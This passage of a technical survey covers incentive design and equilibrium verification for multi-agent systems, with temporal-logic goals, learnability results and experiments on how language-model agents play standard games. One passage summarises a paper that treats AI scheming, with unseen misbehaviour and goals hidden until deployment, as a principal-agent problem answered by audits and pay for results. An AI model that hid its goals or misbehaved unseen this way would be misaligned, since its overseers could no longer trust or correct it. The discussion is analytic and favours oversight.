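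Removing bad equilibria also becomes harder, because different equilibria may require contradictory payments. Suppose agent 1 controls p₁ and p₂ and wants at least one of them to be true. Agent 2 controls p₃ and wants it to be false unless p₁ and p₂ are both true. There are no costs, and the principal wants all three variables to be true but sees only p₁. In one bad equilibrium, only p₂ is true, and the principal can remove it only by paying agent 1 more when p₁ is true than when it is false. In another, only p₁ is true, and the principal can remove it only by paying agent 1 more when p₁ is false. No contract can do both, but a principal who saw all three variables could pay agent 1 for making both p₁ and p₂ true and agent 2 for making p₃ true.

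Hyland and colleagues generalise this with the deviation graphs from the tax model. A contract can remove a set of the cost-free game's equilibria exactly when some deviation graph gives each equilibrium an outgoing arrow and every cycle of observations involves at least two agents. In the example, the cycle involves only agent 1, who would have to prefer "p₁ false" to "p₁ true" and also the reverse. The theorem fits games like this one, where hidden choices cost nothing. If hidden choices differ in cost, the condition on cycles is too strict, because an agent may make a hidden switch to save money, without any payment.

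Deciding whether a contract can achieve φ in some equilibrium is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as it is with full observation. Deciding whether one can achieve φ in every equilibrium is Σ₃ᵖ-complete, one level higher. This contradicts a result in the 2013 paper on Boolean games by Wooldridge and colleagues, who confirmed that their proof contained an error. If a contract achieves φ in every equilibrium and the agents play an equilibrium, φ holds whatever the principal observes, so the principal doesn't need to verify it.

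The same reasoning helps in the repeated corridor when the robots maximise an average payoff. Suppose the owner sees only robot 1's deliveries. It can pay robot 2 a reward of 1 for each of them, which is one of the two schemes that implement F G ¬c with a budget of 1. Jams then eventually stop on every equilibrium run, even though the owner never sees whether there is a jam. An owner who sees only jams can also stop them eventually, by paying robot 1 a reward of 1 in each jam and robot 2 a reward of 1 in every other state. Robot 1 then receives 1 whenever it goes, so it eventually goes in every round, and robot 2 gives way to collect its reward. However, this scheme uses 4 units of budget, and robot 2 ends up making no deliveries.

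### One agent and chance

Randomness can make some goals unachievable. Suppose a robot that chooses to wait has a 1% chance of rolling forward by mistake in each round. When the robots take turns, each round then has a 1% chance of a jam. The chance of no jam is 37% over a hundred rounds, 0.004% over a thousand, and zero over an infinite run. Having both robots wait doesn't help, because both will sometimes roll forward together. No incentive can therefore give G ¬c, or even F G ¬c, a positive probability. The sharing goal G F d₁ ∧ G F d₂ is still achievable, because turn-taking satisfies it with probability 1.

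A Markov decision process is the standard model of one agent acting under chance. In state s the agent picks an action a, receives a reward R(s, a), and moves to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′). *Incentive Design for Temporal Logic Objectives* (Savas, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) adds a principal who may offer extra rewards for chosen actions and pays only if the agent takes them. The principal's goal is a co-safe formula, one that a finite run can confirm, such as "visit A and later B". The principal wants the agent to satisfy the formula with the highest probability the process allows, at the lowest expected total payment.

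The agent plans N rounds ahead, carries out its plan, and then plans again. Let Vₙ(s) be the most it can expect without incentives from round n of its plan to the end, starting in s, and let Qₙ(s, a) be the most it can expect if it begins with action a. The cheapest offer that makes a the agent's only best choice is

Vₙ(s) − Qₙ(s, a) + ε,

where ε is any small positive number. Savas and colleagues call this the cost of control. It compensates the agent for what it gives up and adds a little to break the tie. An offer with ε = 0 would leave the agent indifferent, so no scheme is exactly the cheapest, but the principal can come as close as it likes.

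If the goal is to reach a target, a linear program then determines which actions to pay for. Each variable λ(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The program minimises the sum of λ(s, a) times the cost of control under two constraints. Expected departures from each state must equal expected arrivals, counting the start as an arrival, and the probability of reaching the target must be as high as possible. The cheapest solution may include free loops that an agent could repeat forever, so a second linear program finds the fastest of the cheapest plans. For other co-safe formulas, the principal first adds the state of the goal's automaton to the state of the process.

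In one of the paper's simulations, an agent on a five-by-five grid looks one round ahead and receives random rewards between 0 and 9 for its moves. Without incentives, it moves back and forth between two squares forever. The principal wants it to reach the opposite corner. The shortest route takes 8 moves and would cost the principal 12, while the cheapest takes 10 moves and costs 9, ignoring the εs. In another simulation, the agent plans four rounds ahead and the principal wants it to visit A, B and C in that order. The cheapest scheme gets the agent to waste a move by walking into a wall. The agent then makes its next plan from a square where no reward is within reach, so it will follow the principal's route for almost no payment.

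Savas and colleagues also ask whether a principal could keep its goal secret, since an agent that recognised a hostile principal would refuse the offers. The principal can if the agent plans one round at a time or if each action has only one possible result, but otherwise it may not be able to. Suppose the goal is to visit B and then C, and the agent wants to see the offers for three rounds in advance. By the third round the agent may be back at the start, with or without having visited B, and the goal requires it to act differently in each case. An offer that depends only on the square and the round would be the same in both cases, so the principal has to reveal how its offers depend on progress towards the goal.

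### Not knowing what the agent wants

All these calculations assume that the principal knows the agent's reward function. Savas, Gupta and Topcu drop that assumption in *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (2020). Their principal knows only that the agent is one of finitely many types, each with its own reward function. It looks for offers that lead every type to the target with the highest possible probability and minimise the largest expected payment to any type.

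A principal that doesn't know an agent's type may have to pay more, depending on which outcomes it can reward. Suppose a robot can reach either of two loading bays, and its owner doesn't mind which. One type of robot demands 1 to go left and 5 to go right, and the other type demands the reverse. If the owner may pay for only one of the bays, it must offer slightly more than 5 to be sure that either type will go there. If it may pay for both, it can offer slightly more than 1 for each. Every robot then picks the bay it finds easier, and the owner pays no more than if it had known the type.

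In longer interactions, the agent's responses also reveal its type, so the best offer depends on the whole history. This makes the problem PSPACE-hard, whereas an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time when the reward function is known. If offers may depend only on the current state and action, the problem is NP-complete, and it stays NP-complete if the principal may also reward only one action per state. The problem becomes easy again when one type always demands more than the others, because the principal can treat every agent as that type and use linear programming, though it overpays the rest. Savas and colleagues prove these results for an agent that looks only one round ahead, and show that planning further ahead doesn't make the problem easier.

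### Several agents and chance

With several agents, even checking a formula can be impossible. In *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals*, Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) study concurrent games in which the next state is random and each agent maximises the probability of achieving its LTL goal. Agents may have unlimited memory but may not randomise. No algorithm can decide, for all such games with three agents, whether some equilibrium satisfies φ almost surely (with probability 1), even if the agents take turns.

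The proof makes a game imitate a two-counter machine, a simple program that can add 1 to either of two counters, subtract 1, test for zero, or halt. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it halts. In the game, agent 0 runs the program and reports a counter's value by how many times it goes round a loop. The number of trips affects the chances of the other agents, A and B, to achieve their goals. At each instruction, A and B may leave the game in exchange for a fixed chance of success, which is ½ for A. If agent 0 reports the counters correctly, continuing is exactly as good as leaving. If it misreports in either direction, A or B does better by leaving, because the outcomes of the loops favour one or the other. An equilibrium in which nobody leaves and the program never halts therefore exists exactly when the real program runs forever. (The printed formula is just G ¬halt,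 which also holds when somebody leaves. The argument needs a formula that fails in that case too.)

Agent 0 may have to remember counters that grow without limit, so the natural remedy is to bound memory. The table shows the effect of this and other restrictions.

| Strategies | Does φ hold almost surely in some equilibrium? | Are given strategies an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| General | undecidable | 2EXPTIME-complete, for finite memory |
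| Depend on past states but not actions | undecidable | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Bounded memory | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| No memory | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

"Bounded" means that a strategy has at most Nᵏ internal states, where N is the number of states in the game and k is part of the input. Requiring only finite memory is not enough, because earlier work showed that the problem is undecidable for finite-memory strategies with 14 agents. The bound changes what counts as an equilibrium, because deviations must respect it too. An equilibrium under the bound may therefore fail if an agent has more memory. The bound can also exclude good outcomes. In a two-agent example in the paper, the second agent never achieves its goal in any equilibrium without memory, but with a little memory there is an equilibrium in which both agents succeed with probability ⅓.

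A principal designing incentives has to solve this checking problem for each scheme it considers, including the one that changes nothing. The right-hand column shows a more modest use of the method, where the principal already has the agents' programs and an algorithm can check whether they form an equilibrium.

### Why no finite sample settles a goal about the infinite future

So far the principal has known every transition probability. If it doesn't, the principal or the agents must learn from experience. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, ask when a learner can be guaranteed to be "probably approximately correct". This means that for any ε and δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, it learns a strategy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may depend on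 ε, δ and the size of the process, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

Even the goal F h, "eventually reach h", fails this test. Imagine a robot with two buttons. With probability p, one button takes it to h and the other takes it to a dead end. Otherwise nothing happens and it can press again. Always pressing the right button succeeds with probability 1, and always pressing the wrong one never succeeds. Until the robot has seen a button work, it can only guess which is which. The chance that N presses all do nothing is (1 − p)ᴺ, and a guess is wrong half the time in at least one of the two possible worlds. To keep the chance of failure below δ, the learner therefore needs

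N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, that is 22 presses if p is 0.1, about 2,300 if p is 0.001, and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since the learner doesn't know p, no number of presses is enough for a guarantee. When Yang and colleagues ran existing learning algorithms on this example, they needed more samples as p fell.

The theorem covers all of LTL. A formula is learnable in this sense exactly when there is a fixed number H such that the first H states of any run settle whether the formula holds. Every other formula has a run on which, after any number of steps, the formula could still turn out either true or false. Yang and colleagues use such a run to label the two-button process so that satisfying the formula amounts to reaching h. Safety goals such as G ¬c are therefore not learnable. Neither are the co-safe goals of the previous sections, because a finite run can confirm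 them but there is no fixed limit on how long that run may need to be. Savas and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that the principal knows the probabilities.

A deadline removes the problem. If the goal is to reach h within 100 rounds, the wrong button reduces the chance of success by at most 100p, which is negligible when p is too small to detect. But the principal can no longer claim anything about what happens after round 100. It may also have to write a long formula, since "no jam for 100 rounds" takes about 100 terms in plain LTL.

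Other remedies keep the infinite goal. If the principal knows a lower bound on every non-zero transition probability, it can calculate how many samples it needs. A learner can report the best ε it has achieved when time runs out, though that ε may be 1, which guarantees nothing. Or the principal can replace the formula with a similar objective that gives later events less weight.

### Learning equilibrium strategies from finite runs

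Adalat and colleagues accept such a deadline in their work on multi-agent reinforcement learning. Each agent i requires that φᵢ hold with probability at least qᵢ. Each agent maximises its probability of satisfying φᵢ, and the task is to find an equilibrium in which a chosen agent meets its threshold. Because agents may randomise, a finite game of this kind always has an equilibrium, but it may not have one in which the chosen agent meets its threshold.

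Once training is over and the strategies are fixed, sampling gives a firm guarantee. If a fraction p̂ of n fresh runs satisfies φᵢ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true probability lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of p̂. With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.043. The method certifies a threshold only if the whole interval lies on the right side of it, and otherwise the test is inconclusive. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the agents learned, or on whether their strategies form an equilibrium.

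The guarantee about equilibrium is weaker. It covers Nash-Q, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated values for every joint action and solves a one-round game at each state. Nash-Q converges to an equilibrium if it keeps trying every joint action in every reachable state and if small errors in the estimates cause only small changes in the payoffs of the equilibrium it selects. The second condition can fail when a one-round game has several equilibria, because a tiny error may make the algorithm switch from one to another. In the experiments, Nash-Q finished on only one of the eight benchmarks, the two-player game Stag Hunt, and ran out of time after 96 hours on the others. The remaining results therefore come from methods with no general guarantee of convergence.

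For each of eight benchmarks, Adalat and colleagues report the agent and learning method with the highest success rate, tested again on new runs. The table shows four of these benchmarks. "Gain found" is the agents' total improvement when each in turn was trained further against fixed opponents. The researchers treat a gain of 0.05 or less as negligible.

| Benchmark | Required probability | Success rate | Interval | Gain found |
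|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt: keep hunting together | 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.957–1.000 | 0.000 |
| Pursuit, three players: avoid capture | 0.8 | 0.969 | 0.926–0.998 | 0.002 |
| Coins: collect one's own colour first | 0.4 | 0.503 | 0.460–0.546 | 0.044 |
| Harvest: get an apple without being hit | 0.8 | 0.817 | 0.774–0.860 | 0.206 |

On seven of the benchmarks, the interval lies above the required probability and the gain is below 0.05. Harvest fails both tests because its interval includes probabilities below 0.8 and at least one agent could do much better by changing its strategy. These results are for the best agents, though, so the others may not have met their thresholds.

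In the two-player version of the capture game, a guard tries to catch an intruder on a slippery grid and is supposed to succeed with probability at least 0.3. Adalat and colleagues calculated that an intruder who plays well can keep that probability down to about 0.13. Even if strategies count as stable when no agent can gain more than 0.05 by changing its own strategy, the guard can't exceed 0.18. More training would not help, so whoever set the requirement would have to lower it or change the game.

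## How much depends on the assumption that agents play a Nash equilibrium?

A guarantee about equilibrium runs assumes that the principal knows what the agents want, that each agent finds a best reply to the others, and that all of them play the same equilibrium. The last assumption matters even if the formula holds in every equilibrium. Suppose the robots maximise their average payoff and the owner pays robot 1 a reward of 1 whenever robot 2 delivers, so that F G ¬c holds on every equilibrium run. In one equilibrium, robot 1 goes in odd rounds and robot 2 in even rounds. In another, they do the reverse. If robot 1 follows the first plan and robot 2 the second, they jam in every odd round and both wait in every even round, for ever. Each robot's strategy belongs to an equilibrium, but the two strategies together do not form one, so the guarantee does not cover this run.

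### Who picks the equilibrium?

Unless the principal can recommend an equilibrium, knowing that a formula holds in some equilibrium means only that the goal is compatible with the agents' self-interest. The agents could still play a different equilibrium, such as endless jamming in the untaxed corridor.

If both robots run the same deterministic program and each sees the situation from its own side, they make the same choice in every round and never deliver. They need something to tell them apart, such as a serial number or a coin toss. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested how well copies of a language model coordinate without communicating. Thirteen models played one-shot games, each told only that its counterparts were running the same model. In two-player games, two frontier models consistently did better than the Nash benchmark, while most open-weight models made only partial gains. Performance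 fell substantially in team games with four or more agents. The definition of Nash equilibrium also fits copies that reason alike poorly, because it considers what one agent gains by changing its choice while the others keep theirs, and when one copy changes its choice, the others may well do the same.

Language models do not automatically take turns either. In Battle of the Sexes, two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests built on standard games, language models that could not communicate picked the same option in only 47% of cases. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the older model GPT-4 chose its own preferred option in every round of a repeated version, where people typically learn to alternate. It coordinated better when prompted to predict the other player's move before choosing. In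 simpler coordination games, the models in *GT-HarmBench* mostly picked whichever option was listed first, a convention that works only if every player sees the same list.

### Removing empty threats

A Nash equilibrium may depend on a threat that nobody would carry out. Brice gives the example of a parking lot whose entrance is too narrow for two cars. Suppose the drivers agree on who goes first, and agree that if anyone jumps the queue, all the others will stop for good. Nobody gains by jumping the queue, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But once somebody has jumped it, the others would rather drive home than stand still forever. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those that contain a deviation.

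The corridor resembles the parking lot, but the stricter requirement removes none of its equilibrium runs. If a robot departs from any looping run, even endless jamming, both robots can switch to a pattern in which the deviator waits in every later round while the other goes. (If both depart at once, they can treat robot 1 as the deviator.) This is the same threat that defeats taxes, and it is credible because the pattern is itself stable. The punisher gets the corridor to itself, whereas punishment in the parking lot hurts the drivers who carry it out.

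### Strategies that are best whatever the others do

A dominant strategy is at least as good as any alternative whatever the other agents do. An agent that has one can choose it without any beliefs about the others, and the problem of selecting an equilibrium largely disappears.

Neither robot has a dominant strategy in the untaxed corridor. Robot 2 might wait forever if robot 1 goes in the first round and go forever otherwise, or it might do the opposite. Robot 1's best first move is to go in the first case and to wait in the second, so no single strategy is best in both. Under the alternating norm, which forbids each robot to go in every second round, each robot has a dominant strategy of going whenever the norm allows it.

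Designers of auctions often aim for dominant strategies, such as honest bidding when the winner pays the second-highest bid, but even then their guarantees depend on agents playing those strategies. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran such an auction 30 times with each of two small Llama models. The winning bidder valued the item at 90. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. The right bidder won all 60 auctions, so checking only the winner would not have revealed these errors. But if the runner-up had bid 80, a bid of 75 would have sent the item to the wrong bidder.

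### Agents that act together

Honest bidding is also vulnerable to collusion. Suppose passage through the corridor is worth 0.8 to robot 1 and 0.4 to robot 2. If both bid honestly, robot 1 wins and pays 0.4. If robot 2 agrees to bid 0, robot 1 pays nothing and the two can share the 0.4 saved.

Two solution concepts take such groups into account. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no group can switch strategies so that all its members gain while the other agents keep their strategies. Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative concurrent games*, study the core, which is meant for agents that can make binding agreements. Because the agents outside a group may respond when it switches, they say that a group can upset an outcome only if all its members miss their goals in that outcome and they have a joint strategy that achieves all those goals whatever the other agents do. The core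 consists of the outcomes that no group can upset.

In one of their examples, agent 1 controls p, agent 2 controls q, and both want p and q to be true for ever. Keeping both variables always false is a Nash equilibrium, because neither agent can achieve the goal alone. It is not in the core, because the two agents can switch together. Unlike the set of Nash equilibria, the core is never empty. A member can be found by starting with any strategies and letting groups that can upset the outcome switch one after another. Each switch adds agents whose success no longer depends on anyone else, so the process ends after finitely many steps. Checking whether a formula holds on some or every core outcome is 2EXPTIME-complete, as it is for Nash equilibria, so the better predictions don't increase worst-case complexity.

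In the untaxed corridor, two robots that both miss their goals can agree to take turns, so the core excludes endless jamming. The core still includes the run that repeats a jam and two deliveries, because both robots already achieve their goals there. If jams are charged and the robots can also make agreements to save money, both gain by leaving out the jams, so turn-taking is stable and no run with recurring jams is. The simple charge then implements F G ¬c, which no tax could do if the robots put their goals first and acted separately.

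Agents may also harm each other without gaining anything. Suppose the robots take turns and robot 2 never retaliates. This is a Nash equilibrium, but robot 1 could go in every round without losing anything. It would still deliver in its own rounds, and it would jam robot 2 in all the others. Brice proposes strong secure equilibrium for protocols among agents that do not trust each other. It requires that no group can make an outsider worse off without making one of its own members worse off. To meet this condition, robot 2 must threaten to retaliate if robot 1 stops taking turns.

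The table compares these concepts in the untaxed corridor, where each robot wants only to deliver infinitely often.

| Concept | What it rules out | Looping runs that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | one agent gains by switching alone | all |
| Subgame-perfect equilibrium | one agent gains by switching alone, after any history | all |
| Dominant strategies | a strategy that is not best against everything | none, as no robot has a dominant strategy |
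| Strong Nash equilibrium | all members of a group gain while the others carry on | at least one robot keeps delivering |
| Core | a group of unsuccessful agents can guarantee all its members' goals | at least one robot keeps delivering |
| Strong secure equilibrium | a group harms an outsider at no cost to its members | both robots keep delivering, or neither does |

An outcome that is both secure and in the core satisfies G F d₁ ∧ G F d₂ without any tax. But every solution concept that allows any runs allows some with recurring jams, because jams in themselves don't make these robots worse off.

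### When no equilibrium exists

Every formula passes A-Nash when a game has no equilibrium, and a designer could exploit this. Suppose the robots maximise their average payoff and earn 1 per delivery. The owner announces that if the robots make different choices in the first round, robot 1 will pay a fine of 10 in every later round, and if they make the same choice, robot 2 will. The robot that pays the fine averages at most −9, but it would have averaged at least 0 if it had changed its first choice. The game therefore has no equilibrium, and the owner can truthfully claim that no equilibrium run contains a jam, although it would also be true that every equilibrium run consists entirely of jams.

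Requiring that an equilibrium exist blocks this trick but gives no prediction for games without one. Brice looks for such a prediction in his work on the "temptation of chaos". He fixes a leader's strategy and asks whether it guarantees the leader a certain payoff against every rational response. In his example, the other agents have no subgame-perfect response, so the strategy passes a test that demands a payoff of more than 1 even though the leader always receives 0.

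A leader with unlimited memory can deliberately ensure that no Nash equilibrium exists. It promises another agent a reward that grows each round until the agent claims it, and the agent gets nothing if it never does. Whichever round the agent plans to claim the reward in, it would do better to wait one more, so it has no best response. The leader's strategy then meets any requirement on what must happen in every equilibrium, because there are no equilibria to check.

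Brice's repair uses approximate equilibria. In an ε-equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by changing its strategy, and in the subgame-perfect version this holds after every history. The repaired test, which he calls achaotic rational verification, finds the smallest ε for which such an equilibrium exists and requires the leader's payoff to exceed the threshold in every equilibrium with that ε. In his example, the smallest ε is 1 and the leader's payoff is 0, so the strategy now fails the test.

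Applying the same idea to the corridor exposes the owner's trick. The smallest ε there is 9, and one of the runs it allows begins with a jam, so G ¬c fails. After the jam, robot 2 pays its fine and makes every delivery. This result needs caution because ε is so large. A robot that accepts a loss of 9 per round is as rational as possible in this game, but that gives us little reason to expect it to behave this way.

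For subgame-perfect equilibria with average payoffs, the repaired test is Pᴺᴾ-complete, so an algorithm could solve it in polynomial time given immediate answers to NP problems. Brice proves that the smallest ε exists and has only polynomially many digits. Binary search can therefore find it by checking at each step whether an ε-equilibrium exists, which is an NP problem. One more NP query determines whether the leader's payoff can fall to the threshold or below. To show that the problem is no easier, Brice builds a game from a logical formula so that the binary digits of the smallest ε encode the first assignment that makes the formula true. The ordinary test is coNP-complete, so an algorithm can check a counterexample in polynomial time.

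These results apply to games in which agents take turns. Average-payoff games of this kind always have a Nash equilibrium but may not have a subgame-perfect one. Games with simultaneous choices may have neither.

### Do language-model agents play equilibria?

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves that agents who repeat the same game forever and see each other's actions will eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if they reason in a certain way. Each agent uses the history to estimate the probabilities of the others' possible strategies, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and responds to it. The theorem assumes that the agents' initial beliefs don't rule out what the others actually do, and it excludes some games, such as rock-paper-scissors. In simulations of five repeated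 games, the language model Qwen 3.5-27B behaved as the theory predicts when it followed this procedure. When it only predicted the next move and responded to that, it generally could not sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards.

A principal cannot use the theorem to predict which equilibrium the agents will approach or what they will do before they get there. Robots that learn this way might jam any number of times first, which is compatible with F G ¬c but not with G ¬c.

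Experiments with ordinary prompts give mixed results. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen comparisons of language models with people. The models come closer to equilibrium than people do in contests to guess a fraction of the average guess, but in simulated markets they set prices above the competitive level. High prices can be an equilibrium when the same sellers meet repeatedly, so the models may be selecting an equilibrium that the principal did not want.

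*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), the largest of the recent experiments, tested 25 models on 38 standard games in 51,906 trials. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the number was given in the prompt. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, players in equilibrium never cooperate, because nobody can retaliate after the last round and the same reasoning then applies to each round before it. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot versions.

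The models differ most clearly in the final round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% for people. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Cooperation rates also changed between versions, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, so a tax that works on one version of an agent may fail after an upgrade. The frontier models played only one trial in each condition, so their individual figures are imprecise. The results also don't show whether a cooperative model reasoned badly about the game or was pursuing something other than points. Either way, a principal who computed incentives from the points alone would mispredict its behavior.

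Some agents ignore payoffs. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026), four agents played an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 one-round scenarios about environmental policy. In 12 of these, the payoffs favoured an equilibrium in which everyone acts selfishly and pollution continues. When the prompts described each role's motives, all four models tested almost never reached this equilibrium, even when given the full payoff table. When the prompts left out the descriptions and showed the payoffs, two Qwen models reached it in 65 to 90% of cases, but the Llama and Mistral models still did not. In the other 41 scenarios, where the clean outcome was an equilibrium, the same change cut the larger Qwen model's rate of reaching equilibrium from 96.1% to 16.6%.

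These were small models, and a description of motives can be read as an instruction about which goals to pursue. Still, a tax works by changing the payoffs, so it will not affect an agent that plays its role regardless of them.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that agents tended to cooperate instead of converging to Nash equilibria when the prompt described a non-zero-sum game with several rounds. Most models could follow an explicit instruction to play a best response. A principal who writes the prompts could therefore make the equilibrium assumption more accurate by giving that instruction, but could also tell the agents directly not to jam.

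Departures from equilibrium can help the principal. The standard game closest to the corridor is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. In *GT-HarmBench*, both agents cooperated in 77% of Chicken cases, although either would have gained by driving on. This helps an owner who wants to avoid collisions, but if both robots always give way, neither will deliver anything.

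### Incentives without equilibrium predictions

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* argues that economic theory fits systems of language-model agents because a supervisor cannot see everything its agents see, and the agents may develop goals that conflict with the supervisor's. Each agent has its own context window and may not reveal its reasoning. The paper applies this to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals of its own. It treats unseen misbehavior as moral hazard, and hiding goals until after deployment as a problem of hidden information, like a seller concealing a car's defects. Economists have remedies for both, including audits, pay for results, and tests that separate good agents from bad ones.

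The paper also answers the objection that language models do not maximise utility by arguing that rationality is a deliberate simplification, and that it fits these agents better than people because developers train them to optimise an objective. The second point is weak, because training a model to score well on one objective does not imply that the deployed agent will maximise whatever payoffs a principal later attaches to its actions. The experiments with role descriptions suggest that it often does not.

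The argument supports auditing agents and rewarding results better than it supports exact calculations. Audits can be worthwhile even if agents respond only roughly to incentives. A proof that a reward of 1 eventually stops all jams needs much stronger assumptions. It fails if the robots put deliveries before money or play strategies from different equilibria. A principal who relies on such a reward should test it on the actual agents and repeat the test whenever a model changes. If the principal can forbid actions, the alternating norm prevents jams whatever the robots want and however well they reason.

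## Which objectives cannot be written in linear temporal logic?

A principal may want something that no LTL formula can express, for two main reasons. LTL cannot count rounds in cycles, and an LTL formula is true or false of a single run, so it cannot express goals that depend on which other runs are possible. Some of these goals become expressible if the principal adds information to the game, while others need a different logic.

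### Counting

Suppose people cross the corridor at times 0, 2, 4 and so on. The owner wants it to be empty at those times, but the robots may do as they like at odd times. Let p be ¬c ∧ ¬d₁ ∧ ¬d₂, which means that the corridor is empty. The formula p ∧ G(p ↔ X ¬p) is too strict, because it requires at least one robot to be in the corridor at every odd time. The formula p ∧ G(p → X X p) is also too strict, because if the corridor is empty at time 1, it must be empty at every later odd time. Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, proved that no formula of linear temporal logic expresses this goal exactly.

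We can follow the proof with runs r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. On rᵢ, robot 1 delivers once, at time i, and the corridor is otherwise empty, so rᵢ satisfies the goal exactly when i is odd. The claim is that a formula with n "next" operators has the same truth value on every rᵢ with i > n. The proof builds the formula up from its parts:

- A label has the same value at time 0 on all these runs, because nothing has happened yet. "Not" and "or" preserve this agreement.
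- X φ is true on rᵢ exactly when φ is true on rᵢ₋₁, because dropping the first state of rᵢ leaves rᵢ₋₁. Since φ has one "next" fewer, the claim for φ covers rᵢ₋₁.
- φ U ψ depends on the values of φ and ψ at successive times. These values stay constant until the delivery is n rounds away, and from then on they follow the same sequence for every i. A larger i only lengthens the constant stretch, which makes no difference to "until".

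A formula with n "next" operators therefore cannot distinguish rₙ₊₁ from rₙ₊₂, although only one of them satisfies the goal.

*Expressiveness and Nash Equilibrium in Iterated Boolean Games* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues) uses a general test due to Kučera and Strejček. LTL can express a goal exactly when a finite automaton can recognise it and the goal is non-counting, meaning that once a run has repeated some stretch often enough, one more repetition never changes whether the run satisfies the goal. For goals on finite runs, *On the Expressive Power of Temporal Logic* (Cohen, Perrin and Pin, 1993) gives an algorithm that decides whether temporal logic can express a given regular property.

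One repair is to let formulas introduce a new proposition q that acts as a clock:

∃q (q ∧ G(q ↔ X ¬q) ∧ G(q → p)).

This is elegant, but deciding whether such a formula can be true is non-elementary, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time. Wolper instead added operators defined by simple grammars, which can express the goal and keep the problem PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTL.

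Linear dynamic logic (LDL) is a later logic in the same spirit. Its formula ⟨ρ⟩φ means that some stretch of the run matches the regular expression ρ and ends at a point where φ holds. Gutierrez, Perelli and Wooldridge (2017), in *Iterated Games with LDL Goals over Finite Traces*, describe a file-sharing network whose manager wants a client to upload a packet at every odd step until its file is complete. With steps numbered from 1, they can write this as

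⟨(upload; ⊤)*⟩ complete,

which goes through the run two steps at a time and requires an upload at the first step of each pair. An algorithm can decide whether an equilibrium exists in 2EXPTIME, as with LTL goals. But in this version an infinite run satisfies a formula if some finite beginning does, so it cannot express G F d₁. A run can even satisfy a formula and its negation. On the turn-taking run, "robot 1 delivers at some point" is false of the first state alone and true of the first two states.

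The owner of the corridor can also add the clock to the game. Each state then has an even and an odd copy, which makes eight states instead of four, and the goal becomes G(even → p). The owner can now make a static tax depend on whether the round is even or odd, which previously required a dynamic tax. The robots gain nothing from the clock, since their finite-state machines could already count rounds.

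### Averages and probabilities

Adding a clock to the game does not make goals about long-run averages expressible. Suppose the owner wants robot 1 to deliver in at least half of all rounds in the long run, and an automaton with N states recognises this goal. Consider the run that repeats k deliveries by robot 1 and then k by robot 2, with k larger than N. Robot 1 delivers half the time, so the automaton accepts. While it reads a block of robot 2's deliveries, it must visit some state twice. In every such block, we can repeat the part between those two visits. The automaton still accepts, because it still makes all its earlier visits to accepting states. But robot 1 now delivers in at most k out of every 2k + 1 rounds, which is less than half. Every LTL or LDL formula has an equivalent automaton, so none can express the goal, even if we add finitely many states to the game.

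The usual solution is to state a payoff threshold separately from the formula, as in the algorithms for reward design. Najib explains that nothing is lost by keeping the threshold outside the temporal operators, because averages are prefix-independent, so "eventually the average is at least q" and "always the average is at least q" mean the same thing. An owner who prefers plain LTL can require something stronger than the average, for example that robot 1 deliver at least twice in any four consecutive rounds. This safety property guarantees the average.

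Linear temporal logic also cannot express probabilities, because its formulas are true or false of a single run, and a statement like "At most 1% of runs contain a jam" is not. Methods for games with chance therefore use a formula to describe the run and specify the probability separately. Even then, the resulting decision problem can be undecidable with three agents.

### Options that stay open

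A system satisfies an LTL formula exactly when every one of its runs does, as Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, sets out. Two rules follow:

1. Removing runs from a system never makes an LTL goal fail.
2. If two sets of runs each satisfy an LTL goal, all of those runs together satisfy it too.

A goal that breaks either rule is not expressible in LTL.

The objective "the robots can always still stop" breaks the first rule. Suppose that in every round the robots may either carry on or switch off for good. If the off switch breaks, the only remaining run is the one where they carry on forever. That run was possible before, so every LTL formula that held before still holds, but the robots can no longer stop. The formula F off does not express the objective, because it requires the robots to stop at some point.

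Branching-time logics such as CTL and CTL* can express it by adding "on every run from here" (A) and "on some run from here" (E). The goal is then A G E F off. Najib reduces such formulas to LTL by a standard method. An algorithm first finds every state from which the robots can reach "off" and labels it "stoppable". The goal then becomes G stoppable. This works because what can still happen depends only on the current state.

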